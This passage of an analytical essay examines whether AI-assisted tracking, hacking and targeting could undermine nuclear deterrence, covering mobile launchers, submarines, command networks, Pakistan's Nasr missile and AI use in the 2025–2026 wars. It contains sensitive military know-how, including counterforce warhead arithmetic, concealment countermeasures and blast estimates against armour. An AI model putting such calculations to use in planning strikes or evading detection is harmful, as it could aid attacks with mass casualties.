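3. An attacker can destroy a weapon it is tracking before the weapon moves or fires.
4. A government whose weapons are trackable can no longer count on retaliating.
5. In a crisis, the side with better tracking may strike early because it expects to win. The other may strike early because it expects to lose its weapons, or may loosen control over them so that somebody can still fire.

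Lieber and Press made a large part of this case in *The New Era of Counterforce* in 2017, before the recent advances in AI. They argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They also argue that the United States should avoid cutting its stockpile and should improve its counterforce weapons, which target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The abstract of a physics-conference talk with the same title explains that more accurate missiles can destroy hardened targets, such as concrete silos, and better sensors can find concealed ones.

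AI adds little to an attack on silos, since attackers already know where they are. Its main effect would be on the concealment that protects mobile missiles and submarines.

### What it takes to hit a mobile launcher

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. To destroy one, an attacker has to see, recognise and track it, then hit it before it has gone far.

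Spotting a target by satellite depends partly on the revisit rate, or how often a satellite passes over the same place. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report that one commercial constellation of 21 camera satellites photographs a site about six times a day, and that its owner plans to raise this to as many as 30, or one every 48 minutes. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together in only about 30 percent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. Cameras are therefore unreliable for an attacker who has to find every target at the same moment.

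Radar works at night and through cloud. One type produces images, and another detects vehicles by their motion. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The constellation could have imaged a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes. In a doctoral thesis that simulated attacks on mobile missiles, MacDonald (2021) found that tracking them would require at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

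That cost is falling quickly. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, while adding one of the large ones would have cost about $1 billion. Each small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much ground. If their coverage added up, about 2,100 of them would match the 21 large ones for $10–21 billion, not counting launches. The expense of satellites alone is therefore becoming a weak protection for mobile missiles.

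AI would help an attacker most with recognizing launchers. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the United States probably already has more data than its analysts can digest. States also parade their launchers in public, which gives an opponent pictures for training a model. A good model could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb.

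The remaining problem is the delay between sighting a launcher and striking it. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour, or one kilometre a minute, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. After *t* minutes without tracking, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of *t* kilometres, and covering that circle takes about (*t*/3)² warheads.

| Minutes from last sighting to explosion | Warheads per launcher | Warheads for 100 launchers |
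|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 300 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 44 | 4,400 |

The delay between imaging a launcher and striking it includes the time to interpret the image, give the order and fly to the target. A delay of 20 minutes would require almost half of the warheads in the world's military stockpiles. The number would be lower in practice because launchers need roads or firm ground, but doubling the delay would still multiply it. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Faster software can shorten the analysis but not the flight, so the attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and correct the warhead's aim on the way.

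### How many launchers would survive

Even very good tracking might not be enough. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that the outcome for one launcher does not affect the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 37 percent.

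| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 destroyed | All of 20 destroyed | All of 100 destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The chance of destroying every launcher depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one model guides the whole attack, a trick that defeats it once may defeat it everywhere. Suppose that tracking works in nine crises out of ten, and each launcher then has a 99.9 percent chance of being hit. In the tenth, the defender has a countermeasure that is new to the model, and the chance falls to 51 percent, so about 49 of the 100 launchers survive. The average chance of hitting each launcher is still 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 is about 81 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if the hits were independent.

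Correlated failures make complete success much more likely, but they also make failure much worse. The 0.6 percent figure is no reason for a defender to feel safe, particularly if all its launchers use the same camouflage. But the attacker would have to accept a one-in-ten chance of facing dozens of nuclear missiles, and could not find out beforehand whether its strike would fail.

Decoys change the result more than small improvements in accuracy do. If 100 launchers are hidden among 300 decoys that look exactly like them, an attacker with 200 warheads can hit only half of the 400 objects. About 50 launchers survive even if every warhead hits its target.

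That result depends on the decoys being indistinguishable from real launchers. Suppose a model could correctly rule out 90 percent of the decoys but also misclassified 5 percent of the real launchers as decoys. The attacker would then face 125 objects, 95 of them real, and 200 warheads would be enough to hit every object once and most of them twice. The five misclassified launchers would still survive. Whether AI can overcome concealment therefore depends largely on how well a model can distinguish real launchers from decoys.

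### Hiding from a machine

MacDonald thinks the side hiding mobile missiles has the advantage over the side looking for them. The thesis found that countermeasures to radar tracking were cheap or already available. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) adds that other researchers assume the missiles' owners will operate them badly. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, suggest covering roads with netting, building decoys, moving launchers in short bursts under cloud cover and driving them faster. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites and move its launchers during gaps in coverage.

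A state can also disguise its missile launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common goods lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. They also expect generative AI to produce false radio transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and they think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one.

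Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, takes this idea furthest, arguing in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI helps the deceiver at least as much as the searcher. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book describes its "fog-of-war machines", systems that would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an opponent. Geist also argues that even better sensors would not make total awareness attainable, because reasoning under uncertainty has its own limits.

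Geist disagrees with Lieber and Press mainly about what happens when both attacker and defender improve. Using more sensors makes it harder to deceive all of them at once. A wooden truck may fool a camera but not a radar, and a convincing decoy may also need guards, fuel deliveries and radio traffic. A model trained on a year of surveillance of a missile base could learn to identify convoys that behave oddly. But the defender can save its best tricks for wartime, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, and the attacker's model would then have no data on them before the strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

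Launchers are much easier to find before they disperse. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state that can detect an adversary's preparations to move its launchers may see a brief chance to destroy them in their bases. Dispersing them earlier would remove that chance, but could look like preparation for an attack. A state can therefore be fairly confident in concealment in the field if it disperses its launchers in time, but much less so if it waits until the last moment.

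### Submarines

Submarines at sea are harder to find than trucks carrying missiles. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies search mainly by sound, which the ocean distorts and partly drowns out. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Winter-Levy describes the most favourable case for a country hunting submarines. Machine learning could combine data from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellite radar images of faint wakes. Underwater drones could patrol continuously. Pimpale adds satellites that measure depth with laser pulses, and says that some frequencies can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather.

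Physics limits most of these methods. Fetter and Sankaran write that a fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these, but only if it already knew where to look, and a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres would produce no detectable surface waves at all. Sanchez, in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, found that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. (SSBN is the naval abbreviation for a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles.)

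The exception is AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, concludes that AI can improve detection incrementally but is highly unlikely to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. That conclusion is based on algorithms in the unclassified literature, and a navy could have better ones. Progress in AI is also hard to forecast decades ahead.

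Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better algorithms may not be enough to find submarines. A sonar system searching a large area decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000, it produces ten false alarms an hour. As in missile warning, reducing false alarms means missing more targets. A better model improves this trade-off, but it cannot recover a signal that the ocean has scrambled. Stefanick also doubts that new processing methods will make up for quieter submarines.

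The submarine is also moving. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding it within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The chance is 63 percent after one full sweep and 95 percent after three. If eight submarines are at sea, the chance of finding all eight within three sweeps is only 66 percent, even with a sensor that never makes a mistake. Those found early would have moved by then, so the attacker would have to track each one until the attack.

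The risk differs between fleets. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in waters near home that their aircraft, ships and mines can protect. An attacker has a smaller area to search there, but its own submarines are in more danger. Stefanick expects undersea sensors and drones to help these defenders first, because they are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 assigned to the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

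From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says that this advantage never became large enough for a disarming strike. But the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, and a navy today could also fail to notice that its submarines had become easier to track.

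Submarines are therefore likely to remain a secure means of retaliation for states that have several at sea. The forecasts of Sanchez and Stefanick are more robust than most predictions in this debate because they depend more on how sound travels in seawater than on the current state of AI.

### Small arsenals

The odds in the survival table are much worse for a state with few launchers. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher would almost never destroy all of 100, but would destroy all of 10 more often than not.

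Missile defences make the difference larger. Suppose a state has 20 launchers, and an opponent can destroy each with 95 percent probability and shoot down any missile that survives with 80 percent probability. Each launcher's missile then has a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that none of the 20 does is about 82 percent. With 100 launchers, that chance would be about 37 percent. Even against 20 launchers, the attacker would face almost a one-in-five chance of losing a city, which should deter most leaders in peacetime. A leader who believed nuclear war was about to start anyway might accept the risk.

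North Korea comes closest to this example. Its main opponent, the United States, has accurate missiles, many satellites and some defence against long-range missiles. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably work against a single intercontinental missile, though their success rate would fall sharply against a large salvo. But North Korea could retaliate against South Korea or Japan with shorter-range weapons, so the United States would have to find those launchers too.

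Neither India nor Pakistan has such an advantage over the other. Their arsenals are about the same size, and neither is publicly known to have the dozens of radar satellites that MacDonald thinks tracking requires. Commercial satellites and help from a larger power could partly make up for the shortage. Pakistan's planners may also fear Indian tracking well before it works, and short flight times would leave them little time to disperse their missiles after a warning.

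India has more reason to worry about China, which launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before Fetter and Sankaran wrote. Raja Menon's preference for missile submarines over mobile missiles therefore makes sense, provided that India can keep enough submarines at sea. If only one is on patrol, the force depends entirely on the enemy not finding it.

China was in a weaker position when its arsenal was smaller. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that American radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but still concluded that the missiles were not certain to survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal. An attacker with enough warheads can bomb a wide area instead of tracking each launcher precisely. China's larger arsenal now makes such an attack much harder.

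### Attacks on command networks

An attacker could also try to stop retaliation by disabling the networks that carry warnings and orders. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, though mainly to delay a response while other weapons strike. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that fear of such attacks could push a state to use its weapons before losing them, and that the state might mistake spying on its networks for an attack.

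*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people respond to this situation in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit that they described as very likely to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some teams learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. A team could face both conditions, only one, or neither.

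No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 percent of the teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11 percent of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit did. Only 9 percent of all teams in that scenario launched a nuclear attack, so these percentages represent a handful of teams.

Contrary to Acton's warning, players who knew they were vulnerable usually became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. But some players gave lower-level commanders authority to fire or proposed automatic retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. The game therefore gives little support to the idea that a vulnerable state will rush to strike first. It gives more support to the fear that such a state will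 loosen control over its nuclear weapons.

The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, and some added air strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, though part of the confidence came from the researchers, who had told the players that the exploit would probably work. It is more telling that about 30 percent of the teams *without* an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

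The exploit was also a deliberate worst case. Schneider and colleagues consider one this powerful unlikely unless the target state has built a highly centralised network with few backups. The players faced no live opponent, and only 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. The game shows what people may do if they believe they can disable an enemy's arsenal, but it provides no evidence that disabling one is possible.

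By 2026, AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model and suggests that an attacker could use this ability to confuse or delay a launch-on-warning system, though probably not to take it over. More states can now search for flaws quickly, including in commercial software that might be used in both nuclear and ordinary networks. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but they may be slow to change old equipment that they have to test thoroughly.

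An attacker skilled at finding flaws would still need access to a secret, partly isolated network with separate backups. The Nautilus Institute warns that the practical difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". The attacker would also have to stay undetected, perhaps for months, and then trigger the attack at a chosen minute. Rehearsing on the real network would risk discovery, and a replica would be only as good as the attacker's intelligence about the original. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because commanders could have authority to act once they lose contact.

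Leaders' beliefs about AI's hacking skill may matter sooner than the skill itself. A government that has seen AI models break into ordinary systems could easily assume that nuclear networks are just as vulnerable. The war game suggests that this belief would be most dangerous in a state that thought it had an exploit against those networks.

### Would a large lead in AI end mutual deterrence?

Pimpale argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mainly economic. An attacker has to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos, prevent launch on warning and intercept any missiles that survive. Doing each of these at the necessary scale has been too expensive. Pimpale expects the cost of military hardware to fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s if AI does most of the engineering, which would let the leading state build satellites and interceptors faster than its rival could build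 missiles.

The accounts of the two rocket companies that Pimpale cites do not easily support a tenfold fall in costs. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their products by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that many purchased parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. That may be more true of satellite instruments than of fuel, metal and assembly.

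Missile defence would have to become much cheaper before it could protect against a large arsenal. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even at a tenth of that price, protection against North Korea's missiles would cost $350 billion. Attackers can also add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors, or they can deliver weapons by other means, such as Russia's Poseidon underwater drone.

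Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, because defenders can counter expensive tracking systems with cheap measures and would have years of warning. Their argument is weaker if AI progress becomes so fast that the leading state invents and builds new weapons before others can respond, and Lalwani accepts that this could change the assessment. Factories, launches and sea trials would still take time, but nobody can rule out an unforeseen method of detection.

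*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, responds to that possibility by proposing a new form of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) instead treats the danger to nuclear deterrence as a reason not to race for advanced AI at all. An analysis in Lawfare argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, the country that wins the race will not dominate the world, and if deterrence fails, every country will be less safe, including the winner.

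States may change their forces before anyone knows whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Geist likewise argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. Decoys, netting and quieter submarines would make a worried government's weapons harder to destroy without making them quicker to fire. Putting missiles on higher alert is faster and cheaper, but it would leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

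## What AI could change about tactical nuclear weapons

A government has to move tactical nuclear weapons towards the fighting, unlike long-range missiles, which can stay far away. Pakistan's Nasr missile has a range of about 60 kilometres, so its launcher must be close to the front to be useful, and Indian forces may bomb or overrun it there. Even without AI, the government is therefore under pressure to fire the weapon before losing it, and to let officers near the front decide when.

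Pakistan first tested Nasr in April 2011, in response to Cold Start, an idea that Indian officers and strategists had developed from 2004 for punishing Pakistan after a terrorist attack. Up to eight armoured brigades would cross the border at short notice and seize strips of land up to 50 kilometres deep, which the strategists hoped would be too little to provoke a nuclear response. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*, India would then return the land in exchange for the extradition of militants. In *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy*, Sankaran considers the threat exaggerated because the Indian government disavowed the plan. But the Indian army has since experimented with brigade-sized battle groups, so Pakistani planners have some reason to keep worrying.

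### Who would control Nasr

Pakistan's official position is that its National Command Authority controls Nasr just as it controls the long-range missiles. According to *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed, 2016), each weapon has a lock that opens with a twelve-character code, and the authority holds the codes and would send them to a corps or divisional commander only after deciding to use the weapon. The local commander would then choose the target.

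Many specialists doubt that such tight control would last through a war. Kapur (2017), in *Possible Indian nuclear options in 2030*, expects Pakistan to pre-delegate launch authority at some point in a crisis. Pre-delegation would also make Pakistan's threat more believable, since an officer losing a battle may be readier to fire than a leader far from the front. Kanwal, in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, argues that extremely tight control would make the weapons redundant.

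Some Pakistanis agree. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official of the Strategic Plans Division, wrote that if Pakistan had to choose, "battle effectiveness of the nuclear force will trump centralized control". His former colleague Naeem Salik also expects pressure for pre-delegation and thinks Pakistan should not have taken the risk. The academic Zafar Nawaz Jaspal wants field commanders to have the authority, but Adil Sultan of the Strategic Plans Division sees no value in giving them the weapons early.

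Targets move, which makes central control difficult. Suppose a corps commander asks to strike an armoured column, and the approval and the code take 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a column moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels five kilometres, about twelve times the distance at which a 15-kiloton explosion would destroy a tank. So even if the leadership decides whether to use the weapon, somebody with current information has to choose the aim point. If India cuts the communications link, the code may never arrive. Releasing the codes early would solve both problems, but it would also pre-delegate the ability to use the weapon.

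The leadership also has to judge when to move the launchers forward. According to an American study cited by Ahmed, Nasr can still strike targets well across the border when Indian troops are three kilometres inside Pakistan. Once they are 35 kilometres inside, Pakistan would have to use it on its own soil, which its officials say they do not plan to do. Moving the launchers early avoids this, but India may take the move as a sign that nuclear use is close.

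### Russian weapons in Belarus

Russia announced in March 2023 that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Vladimir Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived. Belarus has its own Iskander missile launchers, but Russia says it keeps control of the warheads. If so, Belarus could fire a nuclear missile only with Russia's cooperation.

The pressure to fire early is weaker in Belarus than in Pakistan. The Iskander can reach targets about 500 kilometres away, so its launchers can stay well behind a front, and Russia has many other nuclear weapons that a war in Belarus would not endanger. The vulnerable moment would come when a convoy carried the warheads from storage to their launchers. NATO might see the convoy as preparation for a nuclear strike, and Russia might fear that NATO would attack it.

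Russia could also hit most of the same targets from its own territory, which suggests that the deployment is mainly political. The Centre for Air Power Studies similarly compares Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine to Pakistan's use of Nasr. It thinks the purpose of both is psychological, and the weapon's effect on the battlefield may matter little.

### How many weapons would stop an armoured advance?

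Tanks are hard to destroy with a nuclear weapon. Ahmed explains that disabling one takes a blast pressure of about 45 pounds per square inch. In a simulated 10-kiloton explosion, a tank 370 metres away was exposed to about 33 pounds per square inch. The blast pushed it about 2.5 metres, but it could still drive off, and it could fire once the crew had cleared sand from the barrel.

*Searching for Method in the Madness* (Nayyar and Mian, 2015) estimates how many tanks one weapon would stop if the tanks were 100 metres apart and the weapon exploded 400 metres above them. The last two columns below extend the paper's blast estimates to a force of 500 tanks.

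| Yield | Tanks destroyed by blast | Tanks disabled by radiation | Weapons to destroy 500 tanks 100 m apart | Weapons to destroy 500 tanks 300 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 10 | 110 | 50 | 450 |
| 5 kilotons | 32 | 190 | 16 | 141 |
| 10 kilotons | 48 | 290 | 11 | 94 |
| 15 kilotons | 64 | 360 | 8 | 71 |

Spacing matters more than yield. If tanks are three times as far apart, each explosion reaches only a ninth as many. The last two columns also assume that the explosions do not overlap, although circles must overlap to cover an area completely. Ahmed reports a slightly smaller blast area and concludes that destroying 500 well-dispersed tanks would probably take 100 weapons of 15 kilotons.

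Thirteen 15-kiloton weapons would stop the 500 dispersed tanks if disabling the crews with radiation is enough, compared with 71 by blast. But unless the dose is very high, radiation sickness can take hours to stop a crew, and by then the tanks may have reached their objective.

Differences in assumptions like these probably explain why other estimates vary so much. Ahmed cites a 2001 calculation by the strategist Ashley Tellis that Pakistan would need 37 weapons of 15 kilotons, or 57 of 8 kilotons, to disable one Indian armoured division. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *What are the requirements for Pakistan to field an effective minimum deterrent* suggests about nine weapons per army division. The Indian army think tank CLAWS estimates that a weapon of 8 to 10 kilotons would destroy or damage only 10 to 12 tanks and infantry vehicles in an armoured group spread over 10 to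 12 kilometres in each direction.

Nasr's yield is secret, but Nayyar and Mian think it could be from a fraction of a kiloton to a few kilotons. Destroying 100 dispersed tanks would take about 28 five-kiloton weapons. Destroying eight brigades of 100 tanks each would take about 225 of them, more than Pakistan's arsenal.

Pakistan might not have enough plutonium either. Nasr is only about 30 centimetres wide, and a warhead that narrow may need eight kilograms of plutonium, twice the usual amount. Ahmed considers a force with one four-missile launcher for each of the eight Indian brigades. At eight kilograms each, its 32 warheads would need about 256 kilograms, but Pakistan had an estimated 150 to 190 kilograms in total in 2016. The stock has probably grown since then, but other missiles also need plutonium.

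Using the weapons near the border would also kill Pakistanis. *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy* warns of civilian casualties in the tens of thousands. Nayan (2025) adds that Pakistan would make only small tactical gains while giving India a justification for trying to destroy it.

Defenders of Nasr can accept all of these numbers because they expect the missile to deter India from invading, not to destroy a division. According to Dawn, when Peter Lavoy, a former American defence official, asked whether mixing nuclear and conventional forces on a battlefield made nuclear war more likely, Khalid Kidwai, the long-time head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, replied that tactical weapons made war less likely. Nayyar and Mian recognise that a single explosion could serve as a warning shot or bring in outside powers to stop the war. The tank calculations are a strong argument against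 buying hundreds of these weapons for fighting, but they have little bearing on whether a few might deter an invasion.

### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented use of AI in a recent war was during the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began in late February 2026. *The First AI War* (Pradhan, 2026), which draws mainly on press reports, describes how American forces used the Maven targeting system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, to find patterns in intelligence data and to identify and rank targets. They carried out almost 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 5,500 in the first ten days.

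That is about 75 strikes an hour at the start and about 20 an hour afterwards. Targets chosen before the war probably explain much of the early pace. Pradhan reports that Israel had collected footage from hacked cameras in Tehran for years before the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Such preparation is much less useful against a missile launcher that leaves its garage after the war starts.

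The evidence on mistakes is harder to interpret. On 28 February a Tomahawk cruise missile reportedly hit near a girls' school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, causing more than 170 casualties. Pradhan thinks AI targeting software "likely" failed to recognise the school as a separate building because its data was from 2016, but does not show that AI chose the target. Pradhan also cites Kuwait's accidental downing of three American F-15s, but the account of that incident mentions no role for AI.

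After India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, Indian officers said the army had used AI to combine intelligence and help with targeting. They gave too little detail for outsiders to judge how much it affected any strike. India attacked with missiles, drones and aircraft, and no armoured columns crossed the border.

These wars show that armed forces use AI in planning strikes and can strike very quickly with it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither India nor Pakistan is publicly known to have lost any in 2025, so the wars cannot show how a government would behave if such strikes threatened its nuclear weapons. The campaigns also relied on aircraft, satellites and spies, so it is hard to say how many of the strikes would have happened without AI.

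### Finding launchers near the front

India would need to search only a small part of Pakistan for Nasr launchers. To hit a target at the border along a 100-kilometre front, a launcher has to be within 60 kilometres of the border. That strip covers about 6,000 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of Pakistan. Nayyar and Mian suspect that the launcher cannot leave the roads and think it looks different enough from other vehicles to be easy to pick out.

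Drones and aircraft can watch a strip like this far more closely than satellites can watch the interior of Russia or China. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies about a kilometre a second, so it could travel 100 kilometres in less than two minutes. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour would move less than two kilometres in that time, and a drone overhead could report its new position. AI could help by searching the video for launchers, which people do slowly and with lapses of attention.

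This could shorten a crisis. Suppose each deployed launcher has a 2 percent chance of being destroyed each hour. About half would survive for 34 hours. If better tracking raised the hourly chance to 10 percent, half would be gone in less than seven hours, and only about 8 percent would last a full day. Leaders would then have to decide within hours instead of waiting overnight.

Ahmed suggests that Pakistan could reduce this risk by sending out some Nasr launchers with conventional warheads to confuse India. It could also reach the same targets from much farther back with the Ghaznavi, a missile with a range of nearly 300 kilometres, by firing it on a higher, shorter path. The Ghaznavi can carry a larger warhead, so it does not need Nasr's costly narrow design. Better tracking would therefore be a reason to give up short-range launchers, though not necessarily battlefield nuclear weapons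 in general.

No public evidence shows that AI has found a Nasr launcher, so this discussion of the technology is conjecture. The pressure AI would add is easier to predict, because Nasr's short range already creates it. In the war game run by Schneider and colleagues, players who knew their command network was vulnerable mostly became cautious about using nuclear weapons, but some loosened control over them. Pakistan might likewise release codes long before it wanted to fire.

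India could create the same pressure without intending to. The Diplomat's *South Asia's Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* warns that the surveillance a government needs for AI decision support could look to its enemy like preparation for an attack on nuclear forces.

### A faster conventional war

Pakistan has not published when it would use nuclear weapons, but analysts usually assume that losing too much territory or too much of its army would bring it close. AI seems more likely to speed up the loss of forces than the loss of territory. Tanks still need fuel, bridges and cleared roads, and software cannot move them much faster. But it can let an air force strike more airfields, depots and artillery batteries in a day, as the opening of the Iran war suggests.

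Kidwai described Cold Start as an attack that would hit Pakistan within 48 to 96 hours. If India could do in 12 hours the damage Pakistani planners expected over three days, Pakistan's leaders might reach their nuclear threshold before they had reliable reports from the front. They might also mistake a limited campaign for an attempt to destroy Pakistan's whole army. Pakistan warned in November 2026 that AI in military operations leaves less time for human judgement and raises the risk of unintended escalation, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026).

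The defender could also use AI to slow the war down. Software that located advancing columns quickly would let Pakistan block them with conventional artillery and anti-tank missiles, which would delay the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. Better information could also reassure Pakistani leaders that an attack was limited. But India has more satellites, aircraft and money, so on balance AI would probably bring Pakistan closer to the point where it would use nuclear weapons.

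In this case, the evidence supports the claim about faster conventional strikes, but the link to nuclear use is an inference. India and Pakistan fought for four days in 2025 and stopped without using nuclear weapons. A faster war might also persuade leaders to stop sooner, because they would see the danger earlier.

Patil and Rawat (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, argue that states should treat AI differently in conventional and nuclear operations. They think a state that restrains autonomy on a conventional battlefield may lose the initiative, but that in nuclear matters AI should only make suggestions. The distinction is sensible for an adviser or a launch system, but it is harder to maintain when a fast conventional campaign is destroying the launchers, radars and command posts that nuclear forces also use.

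### Could accurate conventional weapons replace small nuclear ones?

Nuclear weapons once compensated for poor accuracy. A commander who could not hit a bridge or command post precisely could use one to destroy everything within several hundred metres of it. Accurate missiles and drones make that unnecessary for many targets, and AI can help these weapons find the target and recognise it on arrival.

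Older anti-tank missiles are already an alternative to tactical nuclear weapons. Nayyar and Mian note that Pakistan had ordered more than 2,000 American TOW anti-tank missiles since 2001. If only one in four destroyed a tank, the missiles could destroy 500 tanks, whatever the spacing between them. Destroying that many by blast would take about 141 five-kiloton nuclear weapons if the tanks were 300 metres apart. The missile crews would face the serious difficulty of getting close enough to fire and surviving, but their missiles would not irradiate Pakistani villages or invite nuclear retaliation.

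A large group of cheap drones could damage fixed targets, such as fuel depots and radars, that planners might once have assigned to a small nuclear weapon. Pradhan puts the cost of the American LUCAS attack drone at $35,000, compared with about $2.4 million for a Tomahawk missile, so nearly 70 drones cost as much as one Tomahawk. The drone flies more slowly than a Tomahawk and carries a much smaller warhead.

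Pakistan is investing in accurate missiles. *Pakistan's growing strategic capabilities* (Rizvi, 2026) reports that the Army Rocket Force Command, which the government announced in August 2025 after the fighting with India, tested the Fatah-IV cruise missile on 6 October 2026. A week later, Pakistan tested a longer-range version of the Fatah-2, which its military says can strike with high precision and manoeuvre past missile defences (Xinhua, *Pakistan successfully tests Fatah-2 extended-range ballistic missile*, 2026). Analysts generally regard the Fatah series as conventional. The tests show that Pakistan wants better non-nuclear options, but they don't show that it plans to retire Nasr or that AI guides the missiles.

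Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, Nasr, did not stop India from attacking with missiles and aircraft in the war of May 2025. Prokerala's *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (2026) summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists arguing that the fighting disproved Pakistan's promise of "full-spectrum deterrence", the idea that nuclear weapons would deter attacks at every level. This goes too far, because India did not invade, and fear of Nasr may have been one reason. But if AI makes attacks from a distance more effective, India will have even less need to send the armoured columns that Nasr was built to threaten.

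Conventional weapons cannot replace the shock of a nuclear explosion. A government that wants a small nuclear weapon as a warning, or to prove that it will escalate, gains little from a more accurate conventional missile. Accurate conventional missiles can therefore replace tactical nuclear weapons mainly when the owner wants to destroy something.

### Conventional or nuclear?

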